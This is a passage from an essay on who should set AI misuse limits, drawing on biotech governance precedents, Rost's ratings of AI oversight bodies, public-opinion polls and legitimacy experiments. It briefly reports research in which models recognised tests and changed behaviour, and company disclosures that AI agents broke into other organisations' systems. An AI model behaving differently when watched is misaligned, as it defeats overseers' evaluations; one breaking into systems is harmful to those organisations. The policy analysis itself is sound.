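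The HFEA reported "general support" for allowing mitochondrial replacement if it was safe enough and properly regulated. According to Parallel Parliament's *Mitochondria Replacement* (2013), the government accepted most of the HFEA's advice but acknowledged that many respondents had significant ethical reservations. In Progress Educational Trust's *Have Your Say on Mitochondria Replacement*, a participant in one of the events complained that the organizers seemed to care more about the process of discussion than its content. A later consultation on the draft regulations drew 1,857 responses. Four out of five respondents said only whether they supported or opposed the principle, according to the Department of Health's *Serious mitochondrial disease*. People chose whether to respond, so those numbers did not measure what the public as a whole wanted.

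The HFEA told ministers in its *Mitochondria replacement consultation* that changing the law was a decision "only Parliament can take", and did not treat these findings as permission.

MPs cited the experts' work when they debated the regulations on 3 February 2015 (Parallel Parliament, 2015). Robert Flello objected that researchers had not completed the safety tests the panel had recommended. The health minister, Jane Ellison, answered that the panel expected the remaining experiments to support its conclusions, and that some things could be known only after Parliament had acted. Fiona Bruce pointed out that the HFEA itself had described one of the techniques as genetically modifying a human embryo, a description that Ellison rejected. Other MPs complained that they had only 90 minutes for the debate.

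The Commons approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128. Three weeks later, the Lords voted 280 to 48 against blocking them, according to Law & Religion UK's *Mitochondrial donation approved in UK law* (2015). The members who voted in favour knew that the safety evidence was incomplete but judged it good enough to make the risk acceptable. Voters could find out how their own MP had voted.

Parliament then left individual cases to the regulator. A clinic needs a licence, and an HFEA committee decides whether each patient's future child would face a significant risk of serious illness, as HFEA's *Statement on mitochondrial donation* explains. The regulations took effect in October 2015. Extending them to another technique would require new regulations and another vote, so neither the HFEA nor a minister can do it alone, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Draft regulations on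 mitochondrial replacement techniques echo Council*.

### Applying the three arrangements to AI

If AI companies followed the example of Asilomar, their researchers would agree on a common limit for virology questions. This would be better than each company setting its own limit, since an attacker could not switch to a laxer model. But a virologist whose question a model refuses would have no more say than before. If governments followed the H5N1 example, a safety institute would recommend a limit to a minister, who would publicly accept or reject it. The virologist could then blame someone whom voters can remove, though the company might still ignore the minister. Under the British fertility model, legislators would vote on which kinds of help models may give and to whom, so the virologist would have a vote on the rule through her representative. A regulator would license researchers who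 need more help.

AI moves faster than most of these procedures. Almost two years passed between the call for a pause on recombinant DNA experiments and the NIH's guidelines, and Parliament voted on mitochondrial donation about five years after the Newcastle researchers asked for regulations. Anthropic revised its safety policy several times in 2026. Legislators could not vote on every change to a company's filters.

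Cambridge found a partial solution in its 1977 ordinance, which adopted the NIH guidelines along with any later amendments, so the city did not have to rewrite its law whenever the science changed. But if the NIH moved an experiment to a less strict safety level, a city committee had to approve the change first. An AI law could similarly let experts tighten a misuse limit at once but require a public body to approve any loosening. That would suit people who worry mainly about attacks, but it would be less fair to virologists, because every delay would prolong restrictions on their work.

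Delay also had different effects in the earlier cases. British clinics could not offer mitochondrial donation until Parliament allowed it, so families had to wait through the long debate. American biologists had paused the experiments that worried them most. AI companies, however, keep releasing models and setting their own misuse limits while legislators deliberate, so a slow process leaves the choice of limits to the companies.

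Secrecy is a larger obstacle for AI than it was for recombinant DNA or mitochondrial donation. The main worry in Cambridge was an accident, and teaching residents how one might happen did not make them more dangerous. MPs could read the safety reports on mitochondrial donation and challenge them in public. With AI misuse, as with the H5N1 papers, the evidence could help an attacker. The H5N1 board kept some evidence confidential for this reason, and a citizens' board for AI would probably have to do the same.

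Private ownership makes the comparison with the NIH especially weak. The NIH could impose rules on university biologists because it funded their work, but AI developers do not depend on research grants. Cambridge and Parliament had stronger powers. The city could close a laboratory regardless of who owned it, and British clinics cannot offer the treatment without a licence. A government can therefore set limits on private companies, but it needs a law and jurisdiction over the developer or its customers. Cambridge could inspect every laboratory inside its borders, whereas a country whose residents use a model developed abroad can restrict its sale but may not be able to inspect it.

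The number of decisions differs too. The H5N1 board considered two papers, and the HFEA considers patients one at a time. No committee could review each question that users ask a chatbot.

### Rost's ratings of AI governance

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six existing arrangements for governing AI, rating each on six criteria drawn from political theory. They are the UK institute, the companies' voluntary commitments, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the EU's AI Act, algorithms that help American judges with sentencing, and international nuclear inspections as a possible model for AI. His FDA ratings cover its regulation of medical devices that use AI, not medicines.

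The scale has four levels. "Strong" means working institutions meet the requirement, and "adequate" means they meet it with minor gaps. "Strained" means they partly meet it but have weaknesses that only reform can fix. "Failing" means they do not meet the core of the requirement and have no working way to do so.

| Criterion and question | UK institute | Voluntary company commitments | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
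| Legitimacy: does it publicly justify its decisions in terms that those subject to them could reasonably accept? | Strained | Failing | Adequate |
| Accountability: can an independent body get information, demand explanations and impose consequences? | Adequate | Failing | Strong |
| Corrigibility: can outsiders correct, constrain or halt the AI system? | Failing | Strained | Strong |
| Non-domination: can affected people effectively contest decisions? | Strained | Failing | Adequate |
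| Subsidiarity: does authority sit at the level where it works, with room for self-determination? | Adequate | Strained | Adequate |
| Resilience: does it have backups, and can it withstand stress without collapsing? | Strained | Failing | Strained |

The UK institute does better than the companies on every criterion except corrigibility. Rost calls its legitimacy strained, mainly because it has no statutory basis and ministers have changed its remit. He rates its accountability higher because it publishes evaluations and faces questions from Parliament. But he notes that no one has to tell Parliament or the public when a developer refuses access to a model. The events of autumn 2026 showed how much that gap matters and make his rating of "adequate" look somewhat generous.

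The institute fails on corrigibility because it has no power over developers. The companies score slightly higher because they can correct their own systems and sometimes delay releases. This is odd, because Rost's question is about outside control, and he concedes that a reviewer could reasonably rate the companies as failing too. A company that works with the institute can still fix its own models, and it learns about more faults, so the institute's failing score does not mean that it makes correction harder. Rost rates each arrangement separately, so his scores do not directly measure what one adds to another.

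His legitimacy ratings partly follow from his definitions. Under them, an arrangement fails if private actors exercise something like governmental authority without democratic authorization or accountability to the people affected. Anyone who thinks a company is only limiting its own product would reject that description, and therefore the rating. He applies his view of legitimacy consistently, but the ratings give no independent reason to accept it.

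An elected parliament passed the EU's AI Act, and Rost considers the Act's democratic authorization the strongest of the six. He still rates its legitimacy as strained, partly because it leaves technical standards bodies to turn words such as "fairness" and "human oversight" into detailed specifications without the same democratic authorization. A statute that banned "serious help" with biological weapons and left experts to define it could have the same problem. The UK avoided much of this problem with mitochondrial donation because its Parliament approved two specific techniques.

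Rost made all the ratings himself, and another analyst might rate differently, especially near the boundary between "adequate" and "strained". He publishes his criteria and reasons so that others can repeat the ratings. He also declares a competing interest, since he runs an organization that studies the governance of advanced AI.

Rost suggests that legitimacy and non-domination suffer most as AI systems become harder for their overseers to understand. His six cases cannot establish this because the most advanced models in his sample also have the weakest institutions overseeing them. The poor ratings could come from weak institutional design, from the difficulty of judging such systems, or from both. Rost acknowledges that ordering the cases by the age of their institutions would fit about as well. He adds that without the voluntary commitments, the remaining cases could not support even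 a hypothesis about the trend.

If a regulator's weak design is the main cause of the problem, legal powers like the FDA's would solve much of it. The FDA can recall a product, and it can approve in advance a range of changes that a manufacturer may make to an AI device without a new review. A misuse regulator could similarly let a developer adjust its filters within an agreed range.

If the difficulty of judging advanced systems is the main cause, those powers would help less. Rost cites research in which advanced models recognized with close to 80% accuracy that they were being tested, and changed their behaviour. Even a regulator with full power to block a model might then approve a dangerous one because it behaved well in tests. The FDA's good ratings do not settle the question, because most of the AI devices it had authorized were narrow tools, many for reading medical scans, and none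 used generative AI.

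## What surveys and experiments show about public acceptance

Pollsters ask whether people accept the way an institution governs AI, whereas Rost judged whether they could reasonably accept it. Polls are the main evidence on perceived legitimacy, the belief that a decision-maker has the right to decide. Their results seem at first to conflict, since about two-thirds of Americans want more regulation of AI, but nearly as many doubt that the federal government can regulate it properly.

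### Support for rules

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides some of the best American evidence, because the center draws its panel at random instead of relying on volunteers. In June and July 2026, the center asked 1,320 US adults whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Overall, 68% answered "too little" and only 8% answered "too much". Among Democrats, 80% answered "too little", as did 58% of Republicans.

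In a British survey of 3,513 people published in March 2025, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025).

Misuse seems to be a large part of Americans' worry about AI. In a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults in late September, 91% thought it important to establish guardrails for AI (Claims Journal, *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds*, 2026). Brian O'Neill, an associate dean at the university, said Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans.

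How strict a rule people choose depends on the alternatives they are offered. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group, polled 1,007 likely voters online on 10 and 11 June 2026. *AI Toplines* (2026) reports that 63% preferred a temporary ban on building more powerful systems, while 17% preferred no regulation of AI models. When the alternative to the same ban was mandatory guardrails, including measures to stop AI from helping to create bioweapons, only 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the guardrails. A campaigner could truthfully report 63% support for a ban without mentioning that most of those people no longer chose it when offered a milder option.

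### Companies or the government

AIPI also asked the same voters whether companies or the federal government should develop safety standards and evaluate whether companies were meeting them. It first told them that some officials and industry leaders think companies understand the technology best and should lead the work on standards, while others want a stronger role for government because the risks could affect the public and national security. Sixty-two percent chose the government, 24% chose the companies and 14% were not sure. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents chose the government.

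The result is clear, but the question combines setting the standard with checking it. Someone who objects only to companies checking their own compliance had to choose the government for both. She could not say that public testers should check a limit the company had chosen, which is roughly what happens now, or that Congress should set the limit and an agency check it.

In an October 2026 poll, 1,000 likely voters in Georgia similarly had to choose between more regulation of AI by the US government and self-regulation by companies. Nearly seven in ten chose the government, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgians want government to regulate AI; most oppose data centers* (2026). But Julie Durham, a 60-year-old Republican, told a reporter "I think it's got to be dual," meaning that she wanted regulation from both.

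In the British survey reported in Computer Weekly's *UK public expresses strong support for AI regulation*, more than 75% of respondents said that the government or independent regulators, rather than private companies alone, should oversee AI safety. Nearly nine in ten thought it important that the government or regulators be able to halt the use of products that posed a risk of serious harm. The UK institute has no such power, so these answers are not evidence that respondents are content with the present arrangement.

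The survey was also about AI in general. It covered eight uses, including facial recognition in policing, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025). People who want a regulator to oversee facial recognition in policing may not want it to decide what a chatbot can tell a virologist.

### Trust in the government

People can choose the government over companies without trusting the government much. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of surveys, finds that the public generally supports regulating AI but has low to middling trust in either tech companies or governments to do it well.

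Recent American polls fit that description. In January, Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) reported that 63% of 1,005 registered voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, while 36% had some or a great deal of confidence. In October, Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) described an AP-NORC poll in which Americans had little confidence in either party to manage AI.

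Company leaders do no better. The Pew Research Center's *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (2026) reports that 33% of US adults surveyed in November 2026 had confidence in tech leaders, a smaller share than for the other groups Pew asked about. According to *One in three Americans has confidence in tech company leaders, Pew finds* (2026), 4% had a great deal of confidence that these leaders would act in the public's best interest.

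About a third of Americans express confidence in the government as a regulator of AI, and about a third in the people who run technology companies. Since 62% still preferred government-led standards, many of them must have had some reason other than trust in the government's competence. Alvanetta Alexander, a nurse, gave the Atlanta newspaper one such reason, which is that when companies regulate themselves, "largely they regulate toward their own interest". People can think a judge is mediocre and still want the judge, not the victim's family, to pass sentence. Trust and perceived legitimacy are different beliefs, and a poll that measures one is weak evidence about the other.

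Trust in the government also depends on who runs it. Democrats favor regulation more than Republicans do, but in AIPI's poll 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats supported letting government experts test advanced models for dangers such as bioweapons. Fox News likewise found that 57% of Donald Trump's MAGA supporters were confident in the government's ability to regulate AI. The gap in AIPI's poll could be partly due to chance, because the poll included only about 350 people from each party. If the gap is real, public acceptance of a testing center could change after an election even if the center's staff and methods stayed the same.

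This is a particular problem for a safety institute because its main product is information. Fewer than half of US adults trust information from government agencies, according to AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026). If the US center started publishing again and reported that a model was safe, many people might not believe it.

British evidence on trust is harder to apply because it concerns the government's own use of AI, in hospitals and schools for example. Horton (2025), in *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns*, reports that 40% of more than 2,000 UK adults trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly. Someone could distrust an automated benefits decision and still want a public body to test chatbots.

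### Support for an unelected expert body

Americans tend to trust independent experts to regulate AI more than they trust either companies or the government. In early October 2026, the progressive polling project Navigator Research asked Americans to pick the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI, and 48% picked independent experts outside the government and the AI industry (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A third picked a new federal agency for AI similar to the Food and Drug Administration, 21% picked AI companies and 17% trusted none of the bodies listed. A year earlier, Fathom (2025), an organisation that works on AI governance, also found the most trust in independent experts, but its respondents trusted companies much more than the federal government. In May 2026, Fox News asked 1,002 registered voters who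 should have a great deal of responsibility for AI regulation, and the tech industry narrowly led (*Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, 2026).

| Poll | What people had to say | Companies | Government | Independent experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fathom, 2025 | Whom they trust to govern AI | 50% | 35% | 56% |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Who should have a great deal of responsibility | 54% | 51% (federal) | Not reported |
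| AIPI, June 2026 | Who should lead on safety standards (one choice) | 24% | 62% | Not offered |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | Whom they most trust to regulate AI (three choices) | 21% | 33% (new agency) | 48% |

Support for companies ranges from 21% to 54%, probably mostly because the polls asked different questions. "Responsibility" can mean a duty to behave well or a power to decide, so a voter who blames developers for dangerous products might assign them a great deal of responsibility. Opinion may also have changed between 2025 and late 2026, after companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, but the polls differ too much to show how large any change was.

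The lead for independent experts complicates the case for expert agencies. Experts outside both government and industry might work at a university or a nonprofit, but not at the US center, the UK institute or a regulator. They would also have no connection to voters unless a legislature gave them the job. The group that people trust most in these polls may therefore have the weakest claim to authority from voters. Respondents may just like the word "independent", or they may want an agency's expertise without the politicians who oversee it.

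A federal agency gets much more support when a poll doesn't ask people to compare it with other bodies. The Program for Public Consultation's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 80% of Americans, including 79% of Republicans, favoured a new federal agency that would monitor AI programs, anticipate problems, define best practices, recommend policies and enforce regulation. These respondents were comparing the agency with having no such agency, whereas Navigator's compared it with other bodies. The same person could welcome an agency and still trust a panel of professors more.

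In Britain, CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reports that 89% of people in a nationally representative poll supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. Support was lower, at 58%, when an independent regulator was one of several options, according to a National Centre for Social Research summary that appears to describe the survey of 3,513 people. The summary adds that adults under 45 leaned towards company-led oversight, while those aged 55 and over favoured the government or an independent body. If younger adults keep that view as they age, support for a regulator could weaken.

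People who favour a new agency are also picturing one that works. The Program for Public Consultation described the agency without mentioning an acting director, a small budget or reports that stop appearing. AIPI came closer to describing the real center when it told voters that the federal government had been working with companies to test models before release. After hearing arguments on both sides, 59% supported the testing and 23% opposed it. In a separate question, 65% wanted to require companies to submit their models and 22% wanted review to stay voluntary. The center's agreements are voluntary, so most respondents wanted something stronger than what exists.

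A general liking for experts probably contributes to these results. Most Americans trust scientists to act in the public's best interests, though fewer do than before the pandemic (Kikuchi 2026, *Americans' confidence in scientists*). Eri Bertsou and Daniele Caramani studied stronger, technocratic attitudes in *People Haven't Had Enough of Experts* (2022), a survey of nine European democracies. They measured three dimensions: belief in expertise, belief that an elite should govern, and dislike of party politics. They identified a group of citizens who combine these views and differ from populists, although both groups are dissatisfied with parties.

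A voter can score high on one dimension and low on another, for example by believing in expertise but objecting to rule by an elite. Pollsters cannot distinguish these opinions by asking whether she trusts "experts".

### Trade-offs and election results

Several of these polls mention slower innovation as a downside of regulation. In the Quinnipiac poll, 81% said safety should come before innovation. But "innovation" sounds like a benefit to technology companies. None of the questions described here mentions that limits could keep a virologist from getting an answer or make a patient wait longer for a vaccine.

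That omission could change the results a great deal, because medicine is what people like most about AI. In two rounds of its survey, Annenberg asked about AI's likely effect on 13 areas of life, from jobs to children's safety. Medical research was the only area where more people expected a positive effect than a negative one, by 57% to 16%. A misuse limit trades benefits to health and science against safety and security, and the Navigator poll asked about both. Half of Americans named health and science among the two things that made them most hopeful about AI, while 44% put safety and security, including cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, among their top two concerns.

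Opinions on AI are also only moderately stable. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both early spring and summer 2026 and compared each person's answers. The correlation was 0.64 for opinions on AI's expected effect on the country and 0.55 for opinions on data centers in the person's own area, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. Opinions on virology limits, which most people have probably never considered, might be less stable still. In the spring survey, a third of respondents did not know whether the federal government or the states should take the lead on regulating AI. Tucker's condition that society's preferences be reasonably stable may hold for the general wish to prevent mass death, but these figures give little reason to think it holds for the details of how to prevent it.

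Election results have the same weakness. Lau and colleagues write that voters in the November 2026 midterms appear to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI, citing an NBC exit poll in which more than half said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) report in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that this figure counts answers of "crucial or major factor".

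This is a good reason for Congress to act on AI, but the question covers both AI and data centers. Georgians who opposed new data centers cited the environment, water, electricity and the quality of life nearby, which doesn't show what they think about pathogens. Navigator's figures also suggest that AI was not most people's main concern. A month before the election, 21% put it among the top five issues for the president and Congress. That was three times the share in December 2025, but far below the 61% who chose inflation and the cost of living.

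### Experiments on who decides

A poll records what people prefer but not why. People may favour independent experts because they approve of expertise, or because they imagine the experts agreeing with them. An experiment can separate these explanations by randomly varying one feature of a decision while keeping the others the same.

For *The importance of input and output legitimacy in democratic governance*, Strebel, Kübler and Marcinkowski (2019) ran a conjoint experiment with 5,000 people in eight metropolitan areas of France, Germany, Switzerland and the UK. Respondents chose between descriptions of possible governance arrangements, which varied at random in the quality of their input, throughput and output, and in how much authority they had. Because each feature varied independently of the others, the researchers could estimate how much it affected people's choices.

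Output mattered most, but input and throughput also made people more likely to choose an arrangement, and these effects hardly depended on how good the results were. That counts against the theory of "stealth democracy", which holds that citizens care mainly about the substance of decisions and much less about the process. In *Why it's not just about the outcome*, the same researchers explain that people value participation and transparency in their own right.

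Democratic input also mattered somewhat more when the body had high formal authority, but throughput did not matter more. If the same held for AI, the public might accept having little say over a safety institute that only advises, but would expect more say over a regulator that can block a model. Giving the US center or the UK institute binding powers without a clearer mandate could then make it less acceptable to the public, even if it did the same tests equally well.

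The finding that output mattered most is harder to apply to misuse limits. Respondents read how good each arrangement's results were, but the results of a real misuse limit are much harder to know. Citizens judging one might therefore rely more than these respondents did on procedure, or on the reputation of whoever claims success.

In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019), Peter Esaiasson and colleagues used a large number of experiments to study how people respond to getting their own way, as distinct from getting good results for society. They found that fair procedures make people more willing to accept a decision, but that whether people like the decision has much more influence. A virologist whom a model refuses may resent the refusal almost as much if an elected parliament set the limit as if a company did. Moving the decision to a public body therefore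 probably won't end complaints.

Of these studies, *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022), by Christina Pan and colleagues, deals most directly with a company's own rules. The researchers showed American Facebook users decisions about posts and randomly attributed each one to paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants saw expert panels as more legitimate than algorithms or juries, although the researchers had reason to expect juries to do best because they are independent and represent ordinary users. But whether participants agreed with a decision again mattered more than who had made it.

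This result gives some support to the idea that experts make a company's limits more acceptable. It does not support choosing a public agency over a company, because a platform could appoint the expert panel itself. An AI developer might gain similar acceptance by naming a few respected virologists as advisers, without giving the public any more control.

The stakes are also far lower in content moderation, where a wrongly deleted post can be restored. Most Facebook users can form an opinion of a post, but few people can judge whether an answer about growing a virus is dangerous. People who have no opinion on the answer cannot agree or disagree with the decision about it, so who made the decision may matter more than it did on Facebook. But fear of an epidemic could also lead people to accept any refusal, whoever it comes from.

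Eri Bertsou's *Bring in the Experts?* (2022) found that citizens were more favourable to independent experts designing and carrying out policies than to experts making the final decision. This fits how Parliament divided the work on mitochondrial donation. The 48% who trust independent experts to "regulate" AI may likewise have testing and enforcement in mind, and might still want elected politicians to decide how much risk is acceptable. Navigator's question did not separate these tasks.

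### From acceptance to the right to decide

Knowing how many people accept a misuse agency would be useful, but even 90% acceptance would not give the agency a right to decide. The Chinese study that Abiri cites found that people can become more accepting even of censorship when it has a legal form. People can also accept an agency because they misunderstand it, see no alternative or don't know about mistakes it has hidden.

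Low public acceptance doesn't prove that a regulator lacks legitimacy. A regulator that protected an unpopular group of virologists from a panicked majority might poll badly while carrying out its statute faithfully. Surveys also give every respondent equal weight, although a refusal harms a virologist much more than most other people. And a sample of Americans leaves out people in other countries. GovAI notes that people in China and India are often more positive about AI than people in the United States or Britain.

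Public acceptance matters even to someone who cares only about rights or results, because a body that nobody accepts cannot govern well. A government that has to watch and punish everyone will usually fail. Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), based on interviews with 1,575 Chicago residents, found that people who saw the police and courts as legitimate were more likely to report obeying the law, and not just because they feared punishment.

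Misuse limits are unusual because the model enforces them, so a refusal takes effect whether or not the user accepts it. Attackers never will, but other people's cooperation still matters. Honest researchers who think a limit is arbitrary may switch to a model with fewer safeguards, which rewards the developer that takes the least care. Developers who think an agency is incompetent may share as little information with it as possible. Legislators are also less likely to fund an agency that their voters despise.

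The reply therefore gives a good reason to seek acceptance, and an agency may earn some by explaining its decisions and hearing appeals. The reply does not show that whoever gets the most acceptance should decide. Limits set by a popular developer might work better than those set by an unpopular regulator, but voters would still not have authorized the developer's limits. Beetham holds that power must be justifiable in terms of people's beliefs, which means asking whether people's own principles support what they accept. Someone who believes that nobody should judge their own case has a reason to reject a developer's control over its own limits, even if she has never objected to it.

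### An experiment on misuse limits

None of these experiments compares companies with safety institutes or regulators on misuse limits. An experiment that did would need to keep the limit the same and vary only who chose it and how. Participants could read about a model that either refuses or answers the virologist's question, along with the same plain account of what she and the public stand to lose. Researchers would first ask each participant what the model should do, to separate agreement with the decision from acceptance of the decision-maker. Four comparisons would be especially useful.

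| Descriptions to compare | What a difference in acceptance would show |
|---|---|
| A company decides alone, or decides after a safety institute tests the model and supports its choice | How much public testing and advice add |
| The company follows the institute's advice, or rejects it | Whether people care who really decides |
| The company decides after the institute's tests, or a regulator decides under a vague law | How much binding public power adds |
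| The regulator works under a vague law, or applies a level of risk that the legislature has set | How much authorization by elected politicians adds |

These comparisons need five groups, because some descriptions appear in more than one comparison. If half the people in one group accepted the decision, researchers would need about 1,560 people per group, or about 7,800 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting 55% acceptance in another group at the usual 5% significance threshold. Testing whether the effect differs between people who like the decision and people who don't would take considerably more people.

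Researchers should ask participants separately whether the decision-maker is competent, whether it has the right to decide, and whether they would go along with a decision they dislike. In existing polls, one of these often has to stand in for another. Half the participants could read the real names and records of the US center or the UK institute, while the rest read about an unnamed body with the same powers. The difference in support between the two groups would show how much support for agencies depends on imagining a good one. Surveying working biologists separately would show whether the people most affected by refusals agree with everyone else.

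People may not act the way their survey answers suggest, so researchers could add a small behavioural test. Participants would ask a real model for something harmless, such as a clue to a puzzle, and the model would refuse under a rule attributed to either a company or a public body. The researchers could count how many participants accept the refusal and how many try to get around it.

The most revealing comparison may be between a company that follows the institute's advice and one that rejects it. If participants understood the difference but accepted both limits equally, and more than a limit set without the institute's involvement, then the presence of government testers would be making a private decision more acceptable, whatever they had advised.
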